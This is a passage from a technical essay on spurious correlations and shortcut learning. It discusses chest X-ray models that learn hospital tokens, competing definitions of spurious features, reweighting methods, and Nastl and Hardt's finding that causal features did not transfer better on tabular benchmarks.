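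Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same data. It records which new examples each model classifies correctly, then searches for a subset $s$ of a chosen size $S$ on which the models that do best on familiar data tend to do worst:

$$\min_{s} \; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{s}\big) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

They measure the correlation on a separate set of models to check that the pattern is not peculiar to the models used in the search. For each dataset, the table gives the largest reported subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

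| New data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

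For the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar scans and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 over all the new scans but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. A pattern in three quarters of the data can disappear in the total. In an invented example, model A gets 70% on the subset and 95% on the other scans, while model B gets 72% and 70%. Model A is better overall, with 76% against 72%, although it is slightly worse on most of the scans. A negative correlation on a large subset therefore doesn't mean that the models differ much in accuracy there.

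The publicity for the work claimed more than the evidence supports. Jarvis (2026), in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages match the sizes of the subsets, but the paper reports correlations across many models on those subsets. It does not report that the best model came last. A correlation of −0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between models. The preprint says that the positive overall correlation "is often" a product of pooling different examples, but in the published abstract Salaudeen and colleagues write more cautiously that it "can be".

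The basic finding held up in several checks. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the most often misclassified examples, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. The pattern weakened but remained when the researchers searched with one family of network designs and measured with another.

Systematically wrong labels could still produce a negative correlation, because better models would disagree with them more often. This explanation is unlikely for 77% of the X-rays but plausible for 250 sketches.

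OODSelect also doesn't identify the cue. In the wildlife pictures, the examples it left out included bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame, and those it selected included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using AI models to describe what the selected pictures had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. Waterbirds' makers did name a cue, but only one, and the benchmark's score can miss others.

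Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can classify pictures without training on the task. These models' accuracy on the selected examples rose with their accuracy on the data familiar to the other models, with correlations of at least 0.62. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the vision-language models may have seen all of the public datasets in training, or none of them. In either case, the data can't be divided into familiar and new for these models.

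Some researchers object that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a link between gender and occupation may be present in both the training and test data, so that a model using it does well on average but fails people who don't fit the pattern. This reply applies the worst-group standard to subsets found by a search. The subsets must be restricted somehow, because any model that makes mistakes has zero accuracy on the subset containing only its mistakes.

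## Chest X-rays and the place where a model is used

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs it to work on the hospital's own patients, not on the worst possible mixture of groups. But the developers usually trained and tested the model on patients from somewhere else. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how much this difference matters for chest X-rays.

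The researchers used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2%) than in those from the NIH Clinical Center (1.2%) or Indiana University's network (1.0%). They trained networks on NIH scans, on Mount Sinai scans and on both, and measured each network's AUC, the area under the ROC curve. That curve plots the share of pneumonia cases a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the cutoff score varies. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random scan with pneumonia higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

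| Training scans | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score was therefore a poor guide to how the network would do at any single hospital. Zech and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, but 0.815 is the highest score in the Indiana column, so the table doesn't show that joint training made the network worse at new hospitals. The differences within that column are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

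A rule that ignored the images and ranked scans by their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The published counts imply that in about three quarters of the pairs in that test, the scan with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH. Given its scores within each hospital, the joint network must have ranked at least about 98% of those pairs correctly.

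### The metal token

Zech and colleagues trained a network only to tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai scans. Heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token in the corner of the scan, which technicians place on the patient to mark left and right.

Parts of the scan other than the token also identified the hospital. When NIH scans were divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, image processing or file compression could explain this.

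The heatmaps come from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't prove that the pneumonia networks used the token. A high pooled score doesn't prove it either, because the network trained only on Mount Sinai scans, with none from NIH, reached 0.862 on the pooled test. It may have picked up signs of severe illness, or of the portable scanners that Mount Sinai often uses for patients too ill to move.

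Zech and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that varied the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. The "hospital alone" column, calculated from the hospitals' rates, gives the AUC of a rule that uses only which hospital a scan came from.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana test |
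|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did on the pooled test, which strongly suggests that they used the hospital to predict the disease. Networks trained on the four unbalanced sets also scored lower in Indiana than those trained on the balanced set, as we would expect if they had learned less about lungs. This evidence is weaker because the confidence intervals for Indiana extend about 0.09 in each direction and overlap.

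The difference in rates is partly an artifact of labelling. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, but its software also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. NIH and Indiana used stricter rules.

### Two invented hospitals

An invented example shows how a token can have a high AUC without helping to diagnose patients within a hospital. Hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 scans. Pneumonia appears in 30% of the scans from A and 2% of those from B. Each hospital's token has its own design, and a model ranks every scan with A's token above every scan with B's.

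| Scan with pneumonia | Scan without | Number of pairs | Ranking by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | from B | 300 × 980 = 294,000 | correct |
| from B | from A | 20 × 700 = 14,000 | wrong |
| from A | from A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | tie |
| from B | from B | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | tie |

The AUC on the pooled scans is therefore

$$\frac{294{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(210{,}000 + 19{,}600)}{537{,}600} \approx 0.76$$

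Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50.

Suppose a second model reads the lungs and ranks 80% of pairs correctly, whichever hospitals the two scans come from. A third model ranks scans by token first and uses the lungs only to order scans with the same token. Suppose also that a third hospital, C, uses both designs of token at random.

| Where the model ranks patients | Token alone | Lungs alone | Token first, then lungs |
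|---|---|---|---|
| Across A and B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Within A or within B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Within C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Whether the token is spurious relative to the target depends on the row. If one radiologist reads scans for both A and B and wants to see the most likely cases first, the token is useful and not spurious. Within A, every scan has the same token, so it adds no information and is spurious by the target-relative formula, although using it doesn't change the ranking. In C it also adds no information, but using it lowers the AUC by 15 points. If we instead call a cue spurious only when the rule learned from it increases the model's errors in the target, the token is spurious in C but not in A or B.

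AUC also misses some harm, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a hospital with few pneumonia cases used A's token on every scan, a model that relied on the token could still rank the hospital's patients well but would greatly overestimate their risk.

Under the causal definition, the token is spurious in every row, even where it helps a model predict pneumonia. Moving a token from one scan to another doesn't change who has the disease.

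Oddly, the stability definition may not count the token as spurious. If hospitals A and B are the environments, no design of token occurs in both, so we can't compare how a given design relates to the label across hospitals. Invariant risk minimization could therefore keep the token, since a classifier that predicts 30% for A's token and 2% for B's makes the best use of the token in both hospitals.

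A feature of the lungs can fail the stability test. Suppose a cloudy patch appears on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it. A patient with the patch then has a 77% chance of pneumonia in A but only a 14% chance in B, because the disease is much rarer there. The patch is therefore spurious by the stability definition. This is a reasonable way to apply the definition, since hospitals are a standard example of environments.

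### Definitions that name the target

Some definitions avoid these problems by specifying where the model will be used. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) do this with a causal graph in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*. They call a path between two variables open if it can carry a statistical association, and they sort features by their open paths to the label.

| Type of feature | Open paths to the label |
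|---|---|
| Non-shortcut | All are conserved between training and deployment |
| Shortcut | At least one is not conserved |
| Irrelevant | None in training |

Bellamy and colleagues give the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training scans come from four hospitals with different watermarks, and some of these hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others. A fifth hospital, which will use the model, prints no watermark. The watermark is a shortcut because its link to the disease depends on the hospital and does not exist at the fifth. Cloudiness in the lungs is not a shortcut, since COVID-19 causes it at all five hospitals. Bellamy and colleagues state that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on which deployment settings we consider, whereas the Geirhos definition refers only to harder conditions in general.

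On their account, a shortcut may be an effect of the label, share a common cause with it, or even cause it, as long as the link changes between training and deployment. A cause of a disease in the training hospitals could therefore be a shortcut in a hospital where it no longer causes the disease. Under the causal definition, it would not be spurious in the training hospitals.

Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define "conserved" quantitatively. If it means only that the same arrows exist, colour in Colored MNIST is not a shortcut, because the label determines the colour in every environment, even where the relationship reverses. If it means that the feature must predict the label equally well everywhere, the cloudy patch is a shortcut. The most workable reading is that each arrow on the path keeps the same probabilities. Colour is then a shortcut and the patch is not, because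 pneumonia produces the patch equally often in A and B.

The rule is also strict about features with several paths, since one changed path is enough to make a feature a shortcut. Use of a portable scanner may indicate pneumonia everywhere, because very ill patients can't travel to the radiology department, but it may also identify one particular hospital in the training data. A developer who excluded it as a shortcut would lose the useful information too. Bellamy and colleagues advise removing shortcuts before training, for instance by cropping out watermarks, but they accept that some shortcuts, such as the invisible signature of a scanner, are hard to define. Cropping a corner would have done little in the study by Zech and colleagues, because most regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify the hospital.

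The target-relative definition also appears in work on models that predict which optimization algorithm will do best on a problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) call part of the input spurious if, given the core features, it depends on the answer in training but is independent of it in deployment.

Tanaka and colleagues construct a target to test for shortcuts. Some optimization algorithms use only the ranking of solutions, so stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't affect how these algorithms search. A model that predicts their performance should therefore give the same answer before and after the stretching. On the original test problems, a model with all the features had an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction. After random stretching, its $R^2$ fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that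 stretching can't change had an $R^2$ of 0.45 on both the original and stretched problems.

This convincingly shows that the first model relied on information the algorithms don't use. The restricted model isn't necessarily the better choice, though, because the extra features nearly double $R^2$ if future problems resemble the original test problems. Random stretching may also leave some information in those features, so the independence that the definition requires in deployment may hold only approximately.

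### An unconfounded target

Another approach is to define a target in which the suspected cue is uninformative. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) assume that the label $Y$ and a recorded attribute $V$ both affect the image and are correlated, but that neither causes the other. They consider every target that changes how often each value of $V$ occurs with each label but keeps the overall share of each label and how $Y$ and $V$ produce the image.

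One member of this family is the *unconfounded distribution* $P^\circ$, in which $V$ and $Y$ are independent. To imitate it, Makar and colleagues give each training example the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(Y=y)\,P(V=v)}{P(Y=y,\,V=v)}$$

In the pooled scans from A and B, 16% show pneumonia and half come from each hospital. The weights would be as follows.

| Scans | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
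|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, A | 300 | 0.53 | 160 |
| Pneumonia, B | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| No pneumonia, A | 700 | 1.2 | 840 |
| No pneumonia, B | 980 | 0.86 | 840 |

After weighting, 16% of the scans in each hospital show pneumonia, so the token alone has an AUC of 0.50. Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for $P^\circ$ uses only the part of the image that carries the effect of $Y$, and that its average loss is the same for every target in the family. But 20 scans from B now count as 160, so any oddity in them has a large influence. To make training more stable, Makar and colleagues add a penalty on differences in the network's internal representation between values of $V$.

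They tested this on X-rays from CheXpert, with pneumonia as the label and sex as the possible shortcut. They selected training scans so that 90% of the women but 10% of the men had pneumonia. One test set had the same imbalance, and in the other, half the women and half the men had pneumonia.

| Method | AUC, same imbalance | AUC, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
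| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Combining the weights and the penalty gave the best result on the balanced test. But a model that used only the part of the image the paper's theory allows would have the same AUC on both tests, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.75 suggests that the network still used sex. The ordinary network is also a weak comparison, because it scored only 0.71 on the imbalanced test. With 30% of the training patients having pneumonia, a rule that used only sex would score 0.86 on that test.

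In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, Zheng and Makar extend the method to many attributes and define shortcuts relative to the target. For a family of targets $\mathcal{P}$, $\mathcal{P}$-specific shortcuts are those that would make a model's average loss vary from one target in the family to another. They call the unconfounded distribution ideal. In their example of diabetic eye disease, this is a population in which a patient with the disease is equally likely to be a man or a woman.

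The distribution is "ideal" in the sense that it is convenient for training, and it may not match the patients at any real clinic. The analyst also has to decide which links may change. If only hospitals A and B will ever use the model, and their pneumonia rates will stay the same, the ideal distribution leaves out a difference in risk between them that would be useful for a shared reading list.

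### A test without a target

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present software that looks for shortcuts without asking where the model will work. It examines embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs. Let $E$ be the embedding, $Y$ the label and $A$ an attribute such as sex, age or race. The software looks for

$$I(E;A \mid Y) > 0$$

This means that the embedding contains information about the attribute beyond what the label provides. The paper's introduction describes shortcuts as signals that become unstable when the distribution changes, but the formula includes only one distribution.

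The formula can hold even if the attribute doesn't predict the label. In Zech and colleagues' balanced set, pneumonia was equally common in both hospitals, so knowing the hospital didn't help to predict it. If an embedding still recorded which hospital a scan came from, the test would report a shortcut. It would also report one for the pooled scans from A and B, whether the model was meant to rank patients across both hospitals or to be used in C.

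Zero is a desirable value for this quantity because any classifier that used only the embedding would then satisfy equalized odds. But a classifier can ignore information in its embedding, so a positive result is a reason to look for a shortcut but does not prove that one exists.

The software combines many detection methods, and some give false alarms. On CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the network. But three of the 13 had also flagged every synthetic dataset that contained no shortcut. Without those three, three to five of the remaining ten methods flagged sex. Cajas and colleagues recommend using the adjusted counts.

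### Targets that are unknown or moving

One defence of tests like this is that developers often don't know the target. Even a single hospital can contain several targets. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues later found that the two used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The cue could have raised the AUC only slightly, since the department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51 on those scans. But a model used mainly in the emergency department still has a different target from one used mainly on the wards.

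Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, looked for methods used during development to prepare clinical prediction models for new populations. They identified 18 papers from 1,761 search results and further citation searches. They write that developers rarely use the causal methods in practice, and that a common response to poor performance elsewhere is to update the model for the new population. Their search ended in August 2023 and covered only models that use tabular data, so the review applies better to risk scores than to X-ray networks.

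Methods that aim at a specific target generally need either data from it or strong assumptions about causes. One method gives more weight to training patients who resemble the target patients. It needs the target patients' measurements but not their diagnoses, and it fails if patients with the same measurements have a different risk in the target. For example, a patient with the cloudy patch has a 77% risk in hospital A and a 14% risk in hospital B.

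Other methods train on varied sources without choosing a target. The review describes a study that combined models from five American healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database it had left out. The combination ranked patients better, but its predicted probabilities were still poorly calibrated.

Testing a model at the hospital that will use it doesn't guarantee that it will work there. Ploddi and colleagues point out that the population may change between the test and the model's use. A successful model can even change its own target, because better treatment alters which patients have bad outcomes.

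These are serious practical problems, but they don't show that spuriousness is independent of the target. If we don't know whether hospital C will use both tokens or only one, we don't know whether relying on the token will do harm. A developer can still name a range of plausible targets and check the cue against each.

### The chest drain

A cue can also predict the label well in the target and still be of little use. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out. Drains are easy to see on an X-ray, so a network may learn to detect them instead of the pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, such a model might miss patients who have not yet been treated. They add that such models "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical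 utility".

Tests of trained networks are consistent with this worry. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on scans with drains and 0.77 on scans without them. It cites earlier figures of 0.94 and 0.77 for NIH scans. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a smaller gap, 0.840 versus 0.812, for a model trained on both images and text. These gaps don't prove that the networks relied on the drains, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may be larger and easier to see.

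In a hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 scans show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those patients already have a drain. Among the other 900 patients, 45 have a drain for another reason. A model that looks only for drains has an AUC of 0.875. If every hospital treats patients the same way, this result is stable too. But the model misses all 20 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, the patients a doctor most needs to find.

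Defenders of target-relative definitions can reply that the stated target is wrong. The purpose is to find patients whom nobody has treated, so the target should exclude the 125 scans with drains. None of the remaining 875 scans has a drain, so the AUC of the drain detector falls to 0.50. For a different purpose, such as finding old pneumothorax cases in an archive, the drain would be a good cue.

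This reply works, but it means that the place alone doesn't determine the target. Two people can use the same scans from the same hospital and reasonably choose different targets. Choosing a target also requires information that datasets often lack. CheXpert doesn't include drain labels, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a second network to find the drains and discard the scans on which that network was unsure.

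Excluding treated patients doesn't solve every case either. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia model could learn to give higher scores to portable scans. A portable scan may well predict pneumonia among untreated patients in every hospital, but the doctor who ordered it already knows how ill the patient is. To measure what the model adds, we would have to compare scans only with others from the same type of scanner. Each type of scanner then defines a separate target, within which scanner type gives no information. The definition can handle this case too, but only after someone has decided what the doctor already knows.

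## Income, health and employment records and the test of causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models restricted to causes of the label transfer better to new places than models that use every available feature. They used records about people's health, work, schooling, benefits and voting, and found no case in which the restricted models transferred better. A developer who can't name the target may hope that using only causes works everywhere. The causal and stability definitions together suggest that it should, because the relation between a label and its direct causes stays the same across environments if nothing interferes with the label itself.

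The theory behind the hypothesis promises less than the hypothesis does. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution that we could produce by setting variables other than the label to any values we like. If the features include all the direct causes of the label, the parameters $\theta^{\text{causal}}$ that describe how those causes produce it satisfy

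$$\theta^{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

The causal model thus has the lowest loss under the worst possible intervention. Under a milder one, another model may do better.

### Sixteen tasks and four kinds of feature

Nastl and Hardt took 14 of their 16 tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data, and the other two from earlier work. In each task, the model is trained on some groups of people ("in domain") and then tested on a group left out of training ("out of domain").

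| Label | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US regions other than New England | New England |
| Unemployment | people with a high school diploma | people without one |
| Diabetes | White people | people of other races |
| High blood pressure | underweight or normal weight | overweight or obese |
| Voted for president | US regions outside the South | the South |
| Death in intensive care | other or no insurance | Medicare patients |
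| Correct answer in an online exercise | about 700 schools | 10 other schools |

They sorted the features of every task by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The *arguably causal* set adds features that may both affect the label and be affected by it, and features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the label. The diabetes task has 25 features and 1.4 million survey responses.

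| Kind | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | body mass index, household income, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | 6 | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | state, year of the survey |

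Body mass index is only arguably causal because, although obesity raises the risk of diabetes, insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 where the task had enough training environments to use methods that compare environments. These included boosted decision trees (which combine many small trees), neural networks, group DRO and causal methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM). They tried 50 settings for each kind and kept the one with the best in-domain validation accuracy.

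### Accuracy in and out of domain

In all 16 tasks, the full set of features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set also matched or beat the causal set in all 16. Nastl and Hardt write that predictors using all features "have better in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy", but the count of 16 includes ties within the margin of error. The results support the slightly weaker claim that causal features never did significantly better.

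They also measured the *shift gap*, the out-of-domain accuracy minus the in-domain accuracy. In seven tasks, the full set lost significantly less accuracy out of domain than the causal set, although one might expect a causal model to lose less even if it is less accurate overall. The causal set lost less only for deaths in intensive care, where its models simply predicted the more common label.

In seven tasks, models trained on causal features did little more than predict the more common label. In the intensive care task, the causal set has only five of the 7,491 features, covering age, sex, ethnicity and body size, and a model is unlikely to predict a patient's death well from these. When a model mostly predicts the more common label, its shift gap is also not evidence about whether its features are causal. In the diabetes task, for example, a model that predicts the same label for everyone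 loses 4.7 percentage points out of domain because diabetes is more common there.

Nastl and Hardt report most accuracies only in plots, but a later study, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), gives numbers for some of the same datasets. It averages out-of-domain accuracy over several datasets and five random settings per method. XGBoost uses boosted trees, and VREx penalises differences in loss between training environments.

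| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal set raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points. Adding the remaining features changed it by less than 2 points, and lowered it for three of the five methods. These settings were untuned, so small differences mean little, but the table suggests that the strict causal set did badly mainly because it left out features that may well be causes. Nastl and Hardt's own results fit this reading, since the shift gaps of the full and arguably causal sets were indistinguishable in 15 of 16 tasks. Dropping only the features that clearly aren't causes would have lost little accuracy, but it wouldn't have improved stability.

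### Why a feature that is not a cause can help

Some non-causal features help because they are effects of the label, also called anti-causal features. If diabetes raises blood pressure in every group of people, then blood pressure is evidence of diabetes in every group, even where diabetes is more common. Five tasks had anti-causal features, and adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five.

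Nastl and Hardt call this "astounding", because the anti-causal features alone did no better in domain than always giving the more common answer, and in two tasks did extremely badly out of domain. The in-domain part is less strange, because a feature can be more useful in combination than alone. Suppose 12% of people have a disease, and 25% of those with high blood pressure do. The best guess for everyone is still "no disease", so blood pressure alone can't raise accuracy. Together with other risk factors, it may raise some people's estimated risk above 50%, which changes the best guess for them to "disease".

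Other features help prediction because they stand in for unrecorded causes. The diabetes data don't include age, which is a major risk factor. Blood pressure and cholesterol tend to rise with age, so they can help predict diabetes for that reason as well.

An invented example shows how such a proxy can help even when it is spurious by two definitions. Suppose 80% of people in well-paid industries have a high income, against 20% of everyone else. The data don't include people's industry, but they do include whether people have insurance through their employer. 90% of people in well-paid industries have this insurance, against 10% of everyone else, and having it has no effect on income.

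| | Training region | New region |
|---|---|---|
| People in well-paid industries | 60% | 30% |
| High income, among those with employer insurance | 76% | 68% |
| High income, among those without it | 29% | 23% |
| Accuracy of a model that uses insurance | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy of a model without it | 56% | 38% |

Insurance is spurious in the causal sense, because giving someone insurance wouldn't raise their income. It is also spurious in the stability sense, because the second and third rows differ between regions. But it isn't spurious relative to this target, because the model that uses insurance is equally accurate in both regions, while the model without it predicts a high income for everyone and fails in the new region.

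Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time to find out which ones mattered in the real tasks. Out-of-domain accuracy fell significantly when they removed employer insurance or marital status from the income task, the state from the blood pressure task, and opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control from the voting task. They suggest that these features indicate a person's economic or social surroundings, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it separately.

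The hospital was one of the useful features for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whereas with the chest X-rays it was the cue that failed at other hospitals. The sepsis task splits patients by length of stay, not by hospital, using those who have spent up to 47 hours in intensive care for training and those who have stayed longer for testing. Patients from the same hospital can therefore appear in both the training and test data, so what the model learned about that hospital remains useful.

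### Who decides what is a cause

One reply is that Nastl and Hardt may have sorted the features wrongly. They think they probably made some mistakes, so they tested how much these could matter. They left out one causal feature at a time, and separately added one feature at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. Except in the online exercise task, none of the reduced causal sets had higher out-of-domain accuracy than the full set, and none of the random subsets did significantly better.

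The random subsets are useful because they don't depend on anyone's opinion about causes. If some set of true causes transferred much better than the full set, a random draw might find it. But the income task has 23 features and over 8 million subsets, so 500 draws almost certainly missed the correct one. Predicting lead in children's blood involves only seven features and 127 non-empty subsets, so 500 draws should have covered nearly all of them. The checks therefore make a single mistake in sorting the features an unlikely explanation, but in the larger tasks they can't rule out many mistakes at once.

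The exception is also a problem for the causal hypothesis. In the online exercise task, the subsets that beat the full set all lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. The skill affects whether a student answers correctly, so leaving out a cause improved transfer. Nastl and Hardt found that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. In theory, a change in how often a cause takes each value does no harm, but a model may have seen too few questions on some skills to learn how hard they are. Nobody has shown that this explains the result.

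Algorithms that infer causes from data didn't sort the features any better. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. Another algorithm identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although it is more plausibly an effect. A third, run on data from 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. In the eight tasks with enough environments, IRM and the other causal training methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

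### Causes that nobody measured

A second reply is that the theory requires all the direct causes, and these datasets don't have them. Some tasks clearly lack one. The blood pressure task, for example, divides people by weight, which affects blood pressure, but doesn't give the model their weight. The relation between the remaining causes and the label can therefore differ between the two groups, so there is no reason to expect the causal features to be stable. The unemployment task has the same problem with education.

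This reply defends the theorem but gives up much of its practical use. Surveys and hospital records rarely contain every cause of anything, and a developer has to choose among the features available. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these, and that people who recommend causal methods should produce real benchmarks where those methods work.

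Even a complete list of causes might not be enough, because a cause can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. Reddy and colleagues note that US states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, so the same household income can lead to different outcomes. Income is then both a cause of the label and spurious under the stability-based definition.

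Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounding, in which an unmeasured variable $U$ affects both the features and the label and varies between environments. In their simulation, the label rises with a feature $X$ within every environment but falls with $X$ in the pooled data because $U$ shifts. A regression on $X$ alone gave the wrong direction, and IRM and group DRO gave similar results. Adding summary statistics of $X$ for each environment, such as its mean, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for $U$ improved accuracy further.

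They conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. Write $E$ for the environment and $\phi(X)$ for the features the model extracts. The information those features carry about the label can always be split as

$$I(\phi(X);Y) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) + I(Y;E) - I(Y;E \mid \phi(X))$$

Reddy and colleagues argue that the last two terms cancel under hidden confounding, so that only the information within environments matters. That doesn't follow from the causal graph alone, and their own measurements don't support it. They estimate $I(Y;E)$ at 0.03 and $I(Y;E \mid X)$ at 2.12 for food stamps. The second figure is impossible, because nothing can carry more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no label. Seven of their eight datasets have an estimate above that limit.

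As evidence that real datasets have hidden confounding, they point out that the features, the labels and the relation between them all change from one environment to another. But different eligibility rules could produce the same changes without any hidden variable. So the simulation shows that proxies for an unmeasured cause *can* explain Nastl and Hardt's findings, but we can't tell from the datasets how much of the findings they do explain, because the datasets don't include the hidden variables.

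Using more features doesn't always help when there is hidden confounding. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) simulates interventions that set $X$ from outside, which cuts its link to the hidden variable $U$. Ordinary regression does well under these interventions when there is no confounding, but it becomes more biased as confounding gets stronger. A proxy for $U$ helps when $U$ changes and still affects the features as before. When an intervention sets the features directly, predictions need to be based on the features' causal effect on the label.

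### Mild shifts and the worst intervention

The third reply is that Nastl and Hardt tested a claim the theory does not make. The theory guarantees that causal features give the lowest loss under the worst intervention, but the environments in these datasets differ only in ways that happened to occur.

The toy model of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how large an intervention has to be. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the mean squared error is 10 for the cause and 0.95 for the effect. If something adds a constant $\delta$ to $X_2$, the second error becomes

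$$0.95 + 0.91\,\delta^2$$

This reaches 10 only when $\delta$ is about 3.2, more than three times the standard deviation of the noise in $X_2$. For smaller shifts, the effect is still the better predictor, although it is spurious in the sense that it is not a cause.

Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations where they could shift the label, the features or the confounders by any amount. Using all features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features, in which case using only the causal features gave better accuracy.

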